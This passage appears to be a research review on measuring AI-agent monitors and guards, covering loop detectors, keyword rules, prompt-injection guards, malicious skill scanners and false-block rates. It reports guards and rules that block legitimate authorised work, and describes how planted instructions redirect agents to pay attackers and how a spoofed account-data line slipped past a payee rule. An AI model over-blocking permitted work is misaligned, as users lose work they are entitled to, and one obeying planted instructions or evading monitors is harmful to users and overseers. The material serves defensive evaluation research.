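*CANDID* adds a model's judgement to a deliberately broad repeat rule, which treats clicks at nearby positions as the same action and looks for cycles of two to four actions. In one configuration, loop recovery triggered on 26.6% of steps, and the system kept the agent's original action in 42.9% of those cases. A guard that blocked every triggered step would have blocked those actions too. But the model that confirms a loop also controls the agent, and *CANDID* acknowledges that such a model often can't assess its own progress. Its confirmation is therefore weak evidence that a repeat was unproductive.

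Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, compared a loop rule with their own reading of long runs by an agent that operates a desktop computer. The rule required three conditions:

- a sequence of three actions occurred at least three times;
- the repeats spanned more than 40 steps;
- at most eight of the last 20 actions were new.

The rule agreed with the manual review on 12 of 15 runs. With so few runs, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 96%. The rule flagged an agent that was legitimately formatting a table one cell at a time. It also missed agents that kept switching between different failing approaches, because they never repeated a sequence of actions.

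Kumar and colleagues conclude that a loop detector for real use needs a sign of progress, such as a completed milestone or a changed file. They also found that how well repetition predicts task failure depends on the agent. For a small open-weight agent, a measure of repeated actions predicted failure with an AUC of 0.746. For their stronger agent, repetition measures were no longer among the best predictors, and the amount of text the agent generated predicted failure better, with an AUC of 0.803.

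## Keyword and text-match rules checked against behaviour

Text-match rules misjudge legitimate work for much the same reason as repeat counters do. An attack and a task the user asked for can contain the same words. They differ in what the agents do next or in what the user has allowed, and a label based only on the text can't record either.

### A guard that measures copying

The guard in Xiao's experiments is DonkeyRail, a public program for agents that answer email. It is meant to catch a planted instruction that spreads. One agent reads the instruction in an old email and repeats it in a reply, and the next agent to read that reply does the same. DonkeyRail compares each reply with the ten old emails the agent received as context. It takes the closest match on each of three standard measures of text overlap (BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR), combines the three into a score between 0 and 1,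 and flags the reply if the score is 0.5 or above.

The code that generated the guard's original data treated a reply as "infected" if it contained one fixed phrase about role play. In the stored test set, all 2,995 labels match that check. The guard looks almost perfect against these labels. It flagged all 1,495 infected replies and only 29 of the 1,500 others, and its AUC was 0.998.

The label depends on whether a reply contains one phrase, while the guard measures how much the reply overlaps with an email. Both respond to copying, because a reply that repeats the phrase from a planted email will usually have copied the surrounding text as well. They would disagree about a reply that quotes a harmless email at length, since it has high overlap but doesn't contain the phrase. The stored test set can't have contained many replies like that, or the guard would have flagged more than 29 of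 the uninfected ones.

Xiao also found an arithmetic error in the published results. The original code estimated the false-alarm rate at the 0.5 threshold by interpolating between other thresholds instead of counting the flags. For a version of the guard that uses only BLEU, the published rate was 50.0%, but the actual rate was 1.5% (23 of 1,500).

For the new experiment, Xiao replaced the phrase with a label based on what later agents do, not on the guard's score. The planted instruction is harmless. It tells an agent to add seven to the ticket number in the incoming email, report the result and pass the instruction on. An output counts as "functional" if the next two agents in the chain both report the correct result. Each gets a new ticket number, so neither can succeed by copying an earlier answer.

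With GPT-6 Luna as the agent, 19 of the 72 first outputs were functional. The guard flagged 11 of these and missed 8, a recall of 58% (95% interval 35% to 77%). None of the 72 outputs contained the old phrase, so under the old labels all of them would have counted as uninfected and the 11 correct flags as false alarms. The other model, GPT-6.1 Sol, produced no functional outputs, so the guard's recall for that model is undefined.

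Xiao measured false alarms on 192 legitimate replies from each model, divided equally among four tasks. In the quotation and template tasks, the user explicitly asked the agent to reuse the text of a harmless email.

| Task (48 replies per model) | Luna: completed | Luna: flagged | Sol: completed | Sol: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary acknowledgement | 48 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| Paraphrase | 44 | 2 | 47 | 2 |
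| Quotation | 22 | 37 | 47 | 48 |
| Template reuse | 8 | 31 | 46 | 48 |
| Total | 122 | 70 | 188 | 98 |

The guard flagged every quotation and template reply that did what the user wanted, all 30 of Luna's and all 93 of Sol's. These tasks require reproducing the source exactly, which the guard penalises. Sol probably drew more false alarms because it was better at them.

If each flag had blocked the reply, completed tasks would have fallen from 122 to 90 for Luna and from 188 to 93 for Sol. These are estimates from finished replies. Xiao didn't run a guard that blocked replies, so the agents had no chance to respond to a refusal.

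The overall false-alarm rates, 36% for Luna and 51% for Sol, also depend on the mix of tasks. Half of the test tasks call for copying, probably a larger share than in most people's email. If only a tenth did, and the flagging rates within each kind of task stayed the same, the overall rates would be about 9% for Luna and 12% for Sol.

Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem. For each model, Xiao chose a stricter threshold that produced no false alarms on a separate set of 192 legitimate replies. The test replies used new request templates and email formats, and the stricter thresholds still flagged 15 of Luna's and 69 of Sol's. Only one of the 19 functional outputs still scored above the stricter threshold.

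The guard's score carries some information about behaviour. Among Luna's 72 outputs, it separated functional ones from the rest with an AUC of 0.72. The AUC was 0.64 for separating functional outputs from legitimate replies, which is closer to the choice a guard has to make. That fell to 0.53 when Xiao pooled the results with an earlier run of the experiment. We can't attribute the whole drop from 0.998 to the labels, because the replies are different too. Xiao proves that a perfect AUC on one label guarantees nothing about the AUC on another, so a change of labels alone could cause such a drop, but the proof doesn't show that it did here.

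The behavioural label also has limits. It covers only one arithmetic instruction, placed directly in each agent's context, and requires the result in an exact format. The format seems to matter little, since a looser check on the earlier run raised the number of functional outputs only from 13 to 14. It is unknown whether the guard would do better or worse on instructions that cause real damage.

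### Risky words in tool names

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tests rules that look much more sophisticated than a text match. There are five, and each requires an approval before a certain class of risky action: destroying data, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing settings and devices. An action *a* breaks the first rule when

destructive(*a*) ∧ ¬◆approved(*a*),

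where ◆ means "at some earlier point in the trace". The monitor decides that an action is destructive if the tool's name contains a string such as "delete" or "cancel", and it recognises approvals by keywords too.

The researchers replayed AgentDojo runs in which GPT-4o was the agent. AgentDojo's own labels record whether the attacker's task was accomplished, regardless of the tools' names. The monitor flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 runs with a successful attack (70.1%) and 36 of the 123 benign runs (29.3%, with a 95% interval of 22.0% to 37.8%). The last column below divides the first rate by the second. A monitor that flagged runs at random would have a ratio of 1.

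| Domain | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% | 4.1 |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% | 1.5 |
| Workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% | 2.9 |
| All four | 70.1% | 29.3% | 2.4 |

Banking has the highest detection rate and the lowest ratio, because attackers and users both want to move money. If one banking run in ten were a successful attack, only about 12% of the flagged runs would be attacks. The figure for benign banking runs is imprecise because it comes from only 24 runs.

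Even the 70.1% may overstate the rules' performance, because the labels apply to whole runs. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and a planted instruction later makes it send a second payment through a tool the monitor doesn't recognise as financial. If the monitor flags only the bill payment, it is still credited with detecting the attack.

The approval condition in each rule never affected a verdict. A user can approve an action only after the agent has proposed it, but AgentDojo gives the agent one user message and then lets it work alone. None of the 6,899 recorded runs contains an approval. The condition ¬◆approved(*a*) is therefore always true, and "destructive and not approved" reduces to "destructive", which the monitor decides from the tool's name. The paper acknowledges that a plain list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

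The researchers found approvals almost as rare in STAC, a set of multi-step attacks (6 of 483 recordings), and in R-Judge, a set of agent records labelled safe or unsafe (2 of 571). Recordings of ordinary tasks can contain many more approvals. In τ-bench, agents serve airline and retail customers and must get confirmation before they change anything. The researchers found a user's permission before the change in 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, but they couldn't measure detection because τ-bench contains no attacks.

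More accurate keywords wouldn't have made the rules more precise. When the researchers replaced the keyword classes of 54 tools with their own hand labels, the share of successful attacks flagged rose from 70.1% to 79.9%, but the share of benign runs flagged also rose, from 29.3% to 43.9%. The corrected classes included more of the risky tools, which legitimate tasks also use.

Some of the monitor's errors came from careless keyword matching. Its list of approval keywords originally included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also occurs in the name of the tool invite_user_to_slack. The monitor treated all 595 calls to that tool and a similar one as approvals, and after each it stopped flagging anything later in the run. The financial keyword "transaction" also matched tools that only list past transactions. Fixing these errors raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the benign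 rate from 31.7% to 29.3%.

The rule about moving money was more selective when it also used the rest of the trace. On its own, it flagged 79.2% of successful banking attacks and 44.0% of benign banking runs. Limiting it to payees who had not appeared in earlier account data reduced these figures to 70.0% and 24.0%.

But the new rule recognised account data by its format, which is another text match. When the researchers added a line in that format naming the attacker's account, the rule missed 94% of the attacks it had previously caught. They fixed this by accepting a payee only if the name came from a lookup the agent had made. The fixed rule and the vulnerable one score the same on the original recordings, so the weakness could never have been found from AgentDojo's labels alone.

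### A number check that matched list numbering

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) evaluated a monitor that withholds an agent's final answer when the trace looks suspicious. One check withholds the answer after a second tool error. Another withholds any answer containing a number that appears in none of the tool results, since the agent may have invented that number.

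Withholding answers reduces the number of wrong answers that reach the user, even if the monitor withholds at random. Gurram therefore compares the monitor's precision, the share of withheld answers that were wrong, with the base error rate, the share of all answers that were wrong. Both figures come from a second run of the same tasks without the monitor. A monitor that withheld answers at random would have a precision equal to the base error rate.

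On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld 201 answers with a precision of 0.66, compared with a base error rate of 0.56. The check for tool errors withheld 139 of them with a precision of 0.85. The number check withheld the other 62 with a precision of 0.24, less than half the precision expected from withholding answers at random.

Part of the reason is that the number check doesn't distinguish measurements from formatting. If an agent presents three appointments as a numbered list, the 1, 2 and 3 may not appear in any tool result, so the monitor can withhold a correct answer because of its layout. The pattern also splits a date such as 2026-03-14 into separate numbers.

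The labels behind these figures also came from a text match. An answer counted as correct if it contained the opening characters of a stored reference text, or one of that text's first few longer words. But the reference texts describe the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and don't give the answer, so an agent that made up a temperature for Mumbai would pass. On 100 traces labelled by three people, the rule agreed with the majority label no better than chance (kappa −0.01).

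A text match can also fail an agent that did its job. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task in which the agent made all five expected tool calls and left the database in the right state. The benchmark still recorded a failure because the reply did not contain "1628", a total that included flights the request no longer covered.

Gurram replaced the reference texts with a validator that works from the trace. The tools are simulations that mostly return the same result for the same request, so a program can work out what a correct run should have found. The validator checks which tools the agent called and with what arguments, what the agent changed, and whether the values in its answer match the correct results.

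The validator could check 475 of the tasks, and on those the base error rate was 0.70. The monitor had withheld 186 answers, of which 100 were wrong, a precision of 0.54. Withholding the same number at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. The monitor had looked somewhat better than chance under the old labels and looked worse than chance under the new ones, although the two sets of tasks aren't identical. Like the number check, the validator compares values in the answer with tool results, and this similarity should, if anything, have helped the monitor.

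Some of the shortfall may be noise, since two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini differ on about 15% of labels. Gurram concludes only that the result doesn't support a claim that the monitor picks out wrong answers. Gurram also withdrew the claim, made in earlier versions of the paper, that the monitor reduced hallucination on every model that called tools.

The check for tool errors, the more successful one, owed much of its success to the test set-up. The agents' instructions didn't list the parameters each tool accepts, so malformed calls were common. Once Gurram listed them, the check fired on only 2.7% of traces. The check also can't detect a valid request for the wrong thing. When Gurram replaced one argument in each of 374 runs with a plausible wrong value, such as a different city, it fired on 3.2% of these runs, compared with 3.5% of the same tasks without the change.

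### When a text match is a fair stand-in

The clearest comparison between kinds of text pattern comes from the source code of tools, not from agent traces. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned 14,353 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between AI applications and outside software. The scanner used 31 text patterns to look for eight classes of weakness. It found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions, which was one of the classes. For each of the other seven, Kraishan sampled 42 matches and judged by hand whether the weakness was real.

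| What the patterns look for | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A required software package with no fixed version | 0.93 | 0.81–0.98 |
| A caller's access token passed on to another service | 0.79 | 0.64–0.88 |
| A server open to the network without authentication | 0.71 | 0.56–0.83 |
| A web request to an unchecked address | 0.71 | 0.56–0.83 |
| Insecure handling of passwords and keys | 0.38 | 0.25–0.53 |
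| Permissions that are too broad | 0.24 | 0.13–0.39 |
| Outside input that can run commands | 0.17 | 0.08–0.31 |

At the top of the table, the matched text is almost the entire weakness. If a file lists a package without fixing its version, the rest of the program is unlikely to change that. At the bottom, the text shows only that a weakness is possible. A pattern can find a line that runs a system command, but the line is dangerous only if an outsider can influence the command, which depends on where its contents come from. The patterns already skip comments and well-known example passwords, so better filtering of this kind would probably not close the gap.

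Kraishan was the only rater, and counted undecidable cases as false alarms. Counting them this way lowers precision, perhaps most in the classes that depend on use, where undecidable cases will be more common. But the ordering would change only if a great many of the 35 false alarms among the 42 command matches were undecidable cases.

The same distinction applies to agents. If an organisation forbids its agents ever to call a certain tool, any call to it is a violation, so matching the tool's name in the trace gives a good label. If the organisation forbids only payments that the user hasn't authorised, matching the name of a payment tool shows only that someone needs to check for authorisation. Kraishan similarly concludes that, for code, patterns with high precision can block a software release automatically, while the others should trigger an analysis of where the data goes before a person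 sees the result.

A text pattern that is only associated with the target behaviour can still work where legitimate activity rarely produces the same text. Xiao's guard raised no false alarms on ordinary acknowledgements, so its flags would be far more reliable in an inbox where nobody asks for quotations. The developer has to know what legitimate work looks like where the monitor will run.

Scanners for agent skills can raise false alarms when legitimate work often contains the pattern they match. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that a user installs to extend an agent. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of skills for research, and a scanner reported critical findings in 11 of them. Eight of those declare in their header that they need a credential such as a password or access key. The library's maintainers list this pattern, in which a skill reads its own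 key and calls its own service, as a systematic false alarm.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested YARA rules, text patterns commonly used to detect malware, on 140 skills. The rules flagged 73 of the 80 malicious skills, a recall of 91%, but also 49 of the 60 harmless ones. Their precision was 60%, compared with the 57% that would result from flagging every skill.

A pattern used as a label needs good recall as well as precision, because evaluators treat the items it doesn't match as negatives. *After the Party* (2026) compared a pattern-based scanner for skills with a separate reference standard. About 75% of the scanner's flags were correct (interval 57% to 92%), but it found only 22% of the skills that the standard flagged. If that scanner supplied the labels, a monitor that caught the other 78% would appear to raise false alarms.

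Misses are easy to underestimate when the target is rare. Kraishan also inspected 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, and two (1.7%) had a real weakness. Almost 249,000 files were scanned, so if the 120 were representative, about 4,100 files would contain a weakness the scanner missed, nearly as many as the 4,719 matches it reported. Because the sample is so small, the true number could be less than a third of this estimate or more than three times as high.

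Observed behaviour can settle some of these cases, though a test may end before the behaviour occurs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns, partly with a language model, and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment with fake passwords and keys, and two researchers reviewed the 762 that did something suspicious. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 3.7% of the candidates. They counted a pattern match for password theft as confirmed only if the skill sent the passwords out.

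However, each run lasted at most 60 seconds. Two researchers later reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and classed 93.2% as malware whose trigger had not fired in that time, and another 1.9% as attacks the test had missed. The patterns' precision is therefore 3.7% if the label requires observed harm, and about 95% if it accepts a reviewer's judgement that the skill would do harm later.

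The study is designed so that its patterns do not decide which skills are malicious, but they still affect one of its headline figures. It reports 99.6% precision for the whole procedure on 300 test skills. The 150 malicious skills were ones the procedure had already confirmed, and the 150 harmless skills were ones its patterns had not flagged. The procedure runs only the skills its patterns flag, so the test left out the harmless skills most likely to cause a false alarm.

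## Counting false blocks of legitimate actions

To count false blocks, an evaluator needs legitimate actions that the guard might stop. These can come from pairs of test cases that differ in whether the action is safe, from a collection of ordinary work, or from a log of what a guard blocked. Recorded runs already provide some examples. A guard that blocks calls based on their content would have matched writes the task required, and a keyword monitor fired on 29% of benign AgentDojo runs.

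### Harmless changes that raise the version number

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, built paired cases for agents that edit database records. An agent reads a record, plans, and then writes to it, but another program may change the record in between. Many databases give each record a version number that goes up with every change, and a common guard blocks the write if that number has changed since the agent read the record.

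Suppose an agent wants to put a data snapshot into use. It reads version 17, which has passed validation. Before the agent writes, another program may record that validation has failed, or only update an audit field. Either change produces version 18, but only the failed validation makes the agent's write unsafe.

The test suite, ShiftGuard, covers 16 operations of this kind, such as restarting a failed job or revoking a role. Each harmful change is paired with a harmless one. In 80% of the harmless cases the record's version number also goes up, and in the rest only a separate monitoring record changes. Zheng and colleagues compared three guards on 1,600 harmful changes, 1,600 harmless ones and 320 cases with no change. The first guard checks the record's version. The second is stricter and blocks if anything in the tracked state has changed. The third ignores versions and checks the safety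 conditions at the time of the write, for example that the snapshot has passed validation and is not already in use.

All three guards stopped every unsafe write. Of the 1,600 writes that followed a harmless change, the version guard blocked 1,280 (80%), the stricter guard blocked all 1,600, and the condition guard blocked none.

An evaluator without the twins might have labelled a write as unsafe whenever the version had changed. The published rates imply the following counts.

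| | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|
| Writes blocked | 2,880 | 1,600 |
| Label "version changed": false blocks | 0 | 0 |
| Label "version changed": misses | 0 | 1,280 |
| Label "write unsafe": false blocks | 1,280 | 0 |
| Label "write unsafe": misses | 0 | 0 |

With the circular label, the version guard gets a perfect score and the condition guard has a recall of 56%. The evaluator would therefore choose the version guard, even though it blocks 1,280 harmless writes.

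Zheng and colleagues chose the mix of changes, so the 80% isn't an estimate for real databases. In a separate test, 16 programs changed records at random times while agents worked. As the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%, the version guard's false blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempted writes.

### Why the condition guard scores zero

ShiftGuard counts a change as harmless if the safety conditions still hold after it. The condition guard blocks a write only when those conditions fail, so if its code is correct, it can't block a write after a harmless change. A separate program checks the writes afterwards against its own table of requirements, but the table lists the same preconditions as the guard for all 16 operations. The program and the guard agreed on every trial, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they developed both for the same set of tasks.

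This overlap can hide false blocks. Suppose the guard requires an approval that the operation doesn't need. When the approval is withdrawn, the guard blocks the write, and ShiftGuard classifies the change as harmful because a listed condition no longer holds. Someone who knew the approval was unnecessary would count this as a false block. This problem affects the case against the version guard less, since few people would dispute that an audit update leaves the snapshot safe to use.

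Missing conditions cause the opposite error, letting hazardous actions through. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that the condition guard's conditions did not cover, such as deleting a file that another job has just started to use, or granting a role after its approval has expired. The condition guard let all five through in every trial. The version guard stopped the three that changed the record itself and missed the two where the change was in another table. Blocking on any change to the record therefore gives some protection against hazards that nobody listed, but it also causes many false blocks.

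### Fifty ordinary actions

Researchers can test a guard on ordinary work without first defining what makes an action safe. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) used 50 actions meant to represent normal software development, such as reading files, installing packages and sending email. The guard applies fixed rules, then a classifier trained to recognise planted instructions, and passes some actions to a separate language model. It blocked 18 of the 50 actions (36%) in its strictest setting and none in its default setting, which skips the classifier for seven types of action, including writing files and sending email.

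A monitor that blocks none of 50 legitimate actions may still have a false-block rate of several percent. If the true rate is *r* and the actions are independent, the chance that all 50 pass is (1 − *r*)⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *r* is 5.8%, or 58 false blocks per 1,000 legitimate actions, so 5.8% is the one-sided 95% upper limit. (The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 7.1%.) Bringing the one-sided limit below 1% would take about 300 legitimate actions without a block.

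These limits also assume that the 50 actions are a random sample of the work the guard will face, but Fokou chose them. Fokou also exempted the seven types because the classifier kept misfiring on them, then measured the default setting on the same 50 actions that show the misfiring. New actions might have revealed other types that need an exemption.

The default setting might produce false blocks if rerun on the same actions. In the strict setting, the classifier caused 14 of the 18 blocks. The language model caused the other four, all on commands that both settings handle the same way. Fokou attributes these four blocks to random variation in the model's answers, so the default setting could have blocked the same commands on another run.

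Because of the exemptions, the default setting missed only three of 280 test attacks, while the strict setting stopped them all. Fokou adds that the false-block rate over a whole workload will be lower, because the guard has nothing to block in turns where the agent only talks. Counting those turns lowers the rate, but the user still encounters the same number of false blocks.

### Legitimate requests with unauthorised calls

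An agent may try to fulfil a user's legitimate request in a forbidden way. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests customer-service agents for a simulated retailer. Some simulated customers try to talk the agent into breaking the retailer's policy, and others ask for things the policy allows. An agent can mishandle an allowed refund, for example by issuing store credit to a destination nobody approved.

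The study tested two guards. Tool-Guard applies fixed checks to the proposed call and the database. Policy-Guard uses a language model to read the policy, the conversation and a checklist for the tool being called. Each guard ran in 1,242 conversations with legitimate requests, across six agent models. Hashemi Rad and colleagues compared every blocked call with the calls the task authorised.

| Blocked calls in legitimate conversations | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
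|---|---|---|
| Not authorised | 32 | 52 |
| Authorised, and allowed later | 0 | 175 |
| Authorised, and never allowed | 0 | 147 |

All 32 of Tool-Guard's blocks in legitimate conversations were correct, but an evaluator who counted every such block as false would have recorded 32 errors. But its count of zero false blocks shares a weakness with the condition guard's. Tool-Guard's checks and the lists of authorised calls follow the same retail policy, so the count partly reflects agreement between two interpretations of that policy.

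Policy-Guard blocked 175 calls until the agent had completed a checklist step, such as getting the customer's explicit confirmation, and then allowed them. If the policy required that step first, the block was correct when it happened. Policy-Guard therefore made between 147 and 322 false blocks, depending on whether the evaluator's labels take timing into account.

### Logs of blocked calls

Using a log means nobody has to choose the test actions, but a log of blocks doesn't show whether the guard's decisions were right. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard that refuses any change it can't find a sufficiently reliable way to undo. The guard blocked 1,745 tool calls on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company.

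The calls the guard blocked most often included returns and exchanges of delivered orders, which customers may legitimately request. Nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or authorised. Kang and colleagues therefore conclude that they cannot tell from the log how often the guard was wrong or how much harm it prevented.

Task scores give some indirect evidence of false blocks. With GPT-OSS-120B as the agent, the average score on retail tasks fell from 0.455 without the guard to 0.213 with it, as it would if the guard blocked many legitimate actions. Scores on airline tasks rose for four of the six agents, but that doesn't show that the blocks there were correct, because a weak agent may score better by doing less. With Qwen3-8B, a small model, a version of the guard that refused nearly every change raised the airline score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in a separate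 run.

A log of an unguarded agent's actions can be more useful for counting false blocks. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn written policies into rules, then applies each rule to recorded calls from runs in which the unguarded agent succeeded. One policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule forbade payment requests for overdue bills. It would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

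The task outcomes did not come from the rule, so they could contradict it. They are still imperfect labels for individual calls, because a successful run may include a call the policy forbids. Yu and colleagues also point out that a live agent could try something else after a refusal, which a recording can't show.

Some false blocks can be predicted by reading the rule. The language model turned an instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. That included the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could get past the first step.

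Yu and colleagues check whether each rule blocks the tools needed to satisfy it, and exempt those tools if it does. They found this defect in four of 53 candidate rules for the retail tasks. The check covers one rule at a time, so it can't detect two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other.

### Labels that cover only one kind of violation

The false-block rate also depends on which violations the labels cover. In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) labelled 3,112 actions by the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, taken from normal runs and from runs with planted instructions. They labelled an action "block" only if it resulted from the planted instructions and advanced the attacker's goal. They labelled every other action "pass", even if it broke an unrelated rule. They warn that their false-block rate is therefore not a general false-alarm rate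 for policy compliance.

In one group of Codex runs, the user had forbidden the agent to create files, but the skills loaded for the task required it to write one. The agent's writes were labeled "pass" because they did not advance an attack. PAA, the guard that Liu and colleagues propose, traces each part of a proposed action to its source in the record. Using GPT-5.5, PAA blocked 86 of the 91 "pass" actions in this group and cited the user's prohibition.

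Those 86 blocks were half of PAA's false blocks on the Codex runs with that model. Excluding them lowers its false-block rate from 14.0% to 7.6%. Liu and colleagues made this calculation after seeing the results and kept 14.0% as the main figure. An evaluator whose labels covered every unauthorised action could count many of the 86 blocks as correct.

A guard can also have a low false-block rate because it doesn't judge some actions. Two competing guards, VIGIL and ARGUS, give no verdict on an agent's final message, and the main comparison counts a missing verdict as a pass. With Claude Sonnet 5 as its model, ARGUS had a false-block rate of 32.5% on all Claude Code actions and 48.1% on the tool calls that all three guards can judge. PAA's rate rose only from 6.0% to 7.0%.

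### Blocked actions, failed tasks and delay

A false block may briefly delay the user or make the whole task fail, and one failed task can involve several blocks. In TACT-Bench, the 147 authorised calls that Policy-Guard never allowed came from 101 conversations, of which 100 failed. Across all the legitimate conversations, failures rose by 83, from 91 without a guard to 174 with Policy-Guard. Because the increase is smaller than 100, some of those 100 conversations would have failed anyway or the guard prevented failures elsewhere. With Tool-Guard, the average success rate on legitimate requests rose from 92.7% to 95.6%.

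On attacks alone, Policy-Guard looks slightly better than Tool-Guard. It lowered the rate at which attacks made the agent fail by 9.4 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for Tool-Guard. Some of its blocks can also remove conversations from the attack results. In another test, the customer makes a legitimate request before attempting an attack in the same conversation. With Policy-Guard, GPT-5.6 Sol handed 29 customers to a human before completing the first request, compared with two without a guard. The benchmark excludes these conversations from the failure rate because the attack never began, and reports their number separately.

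A small change to one rule can make many tasks impossible. Yu and colleagues repaired a rule for AgentDojo's Slack tasks that had never fired because it checked for an argument the tool didn't have. After the repair, the rule blocked the agent from sending anything to a destination the user hadn't named. The number of attacks that got through fell from 15 of 105 to none, but the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many of the legitimate tasks require the agent to read something to find out where to send a message.

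The harm a block does also depends on when in the run it happens. Liu and colleagues applied PAA's recorded decisions to normal runs. With GPT-5.5 as its model, PAA would have interrupted 11% to 16% of the runs that included an outside action or a lasting change. It would have withheld the finished result in 21% to 38% of all normal runs. An interruption can leave the work unfinished, but a person can still release a withheld result.

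Retrying can turn a block into a short delay. ShiftGuard also tests a database transaction that detects a conflicting change, rereads the record, checks the safety conditions and tries again. The transaction had to retry after every change to the record, including the 1,280 harmless ones. It still completed as many writes as the condition guard, but its median time was 0.68 milliseconds instead of 0.19. Counting only first refusals would give the same 80% as for the version guard, although no harmless write was lost.

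Leaving the retry to the agent is riskier. Zheng and colleagues tested four small models after correct blocks, where any retry of the same write was unsafe. When the notice contained only a version-change message and a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models retried in 48.2% of cases. When it included the failed condition and the current value, they retried in 1.6%. A guard with many false blocks therefore needs informative refusals so that agents retry harmless writes but not unsafe ones.

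Guards can also slow the actions they allow. In Fokou's tests, fixed rules took less than a millisecond, while the classifier and the language model each took a median of about two seconds. Yu and colleagues rebuilt a guard that calls a language model before every change, and the average simulated conversation took 74% longer. A false-block rate doesn't measure this delay, since the delay affects legitimate actions that the guard allows.

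## Labels made independently of the monitor

In TACT-Bench, the number of false blocks depended on which calls someone had labelled as authorised. To grade any monitor, an evaluator needs labels from a source that doesn't use the monitor's rule. These labels can come from people, from language models, or from how someone built the test case. All of these sources produce some wrong labels, and some of the errors leave the labels looking consistent.

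### Blind human review

The most direct method is to ask people who can't see the monitor's output:

1. Write a definition of the target behaviour that does not mention the monitor's rule.
2. Draw a sample of actions and remove the monitor's flags and scores.
3. Give the annotators the user's request, the agent's permissions and the trace up to the action.
4. Have at least two people label each item separately, and let them mark items they can't decide.
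5. Calculate their agreement before they discuss anything. Then settle the disagreements, but keep the original labels.

In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) followed most of this procedure for agents that look for security weaknesses in computer systems. These agents may access only the machines and use only the techniques that the user has permitted. Five professional penetration testers labelled all 4,897 tool calls in 100 runs. For each call, they saw the general policy, the user's instructions and everything the agent had done so far.

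The experts were unanimous on 88.1% of the calls. That sounds high, but only 7.7% of the calls were violations, so even careless annotators who usually answered "legitimate" would agree most of the time. Kappa corrects for this. If two annotators agree on a share *p*ₒ of the items, and would agree on a share *p*ₑ by assigning labels at random at their own usual rates, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ).

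Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators, was 0.64 for the five experts. About 580 calls had a split vote, more than the roughly 380 that had a majority verdict of "violation".

Caldwell and colleagues also scored each expert against the majority of the other four. The experts' average F1 was 0.78, and the best of the eight language models they tested as guards reached 0.66. The experts' average is a more realistic comparison for a guard than a perfect score of 1, but a guard could exceed it because a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes.

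Agreement was much lower for the detector that Adeniji and colleagues audited, which treats a repeated calculator expression as a sign that the agent verified its result. In their tests, the calculator gave a wrong answer about 15% of the time. The first reviewer, who could see the detector's labels, agreed with it on 67 of 81 traces, or 82.7%. But the detector found verification in 16 traces and the reviewer in only six, four of which were among the detector's 16. At those rates, chance alone would produce 75.8% agreement, so kappa is (0.827 − 0.758)/(1 − 0.758) = 0.29.

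Two other annotators then labelled 40 randomly chosen traces without seeing any earlier labels. The detector's kappa was 0.28 with one of them and −0.18 with the other, which is worse than chance. However, the annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.29, so their labels are too unreliable to establish how accurate the detector is. The same two annotators agreed in all 20 cases where both could judge whether the agent had recovered from a wrong value, so the low agreement probably comes from the question about verification.

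Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had better results with a more concrete question in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* They built a detector for language models that get stuck repeating text. It flags an output that ends in an exact repetition of a short passage, or that has at least four consecutive lines with the same content. Reviewers who saw only the text and the definitions agreed on 69 of 81 outputs, and a third judgement settled the other 12. Against the final labels, the detector had a precision of 0.878 (36/41) and a recall of 0.818 (36/44).

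The errors showed how to improve the rule. All eight misses contained repeated blocks that were too long for the detector's limit or varied slightly each time. Four of the five false alarms came from formatting lines that the program had reduced to empty text and then treated as identical. The audit examined repeated text and did not assess whether a repeated tool call was useful.

After their first review, Adeniji and colleagues revised another detector, which judged whether a wrong value had affected the answer. Agreement on the same traces rose from 14 of 18 to 18 of 18, but they treat the second figure as an upper bound because they had used the reviewed cases to revise the detector.

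### Agreement under a shared codebook

Annotators usually work from a codebook, a written guide to what counts as a positive. A clear codebook improves agreement between annotators even if its definition of a positive is wrong.

Developers write security rules in plain language for the coding agent Claude Code, in a file called CLAUDE.md. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined how many of these rules matched one of the product's built-in controls, which can block an action whatever the model decides. Two security practitioners labelled 180 passages without seeing each other's answers or those of a language model that had classified the same passages. Both considered 115 of the passages to be security rules, and for 111 of those they agreed on whether a control matched (kappa 0.89).

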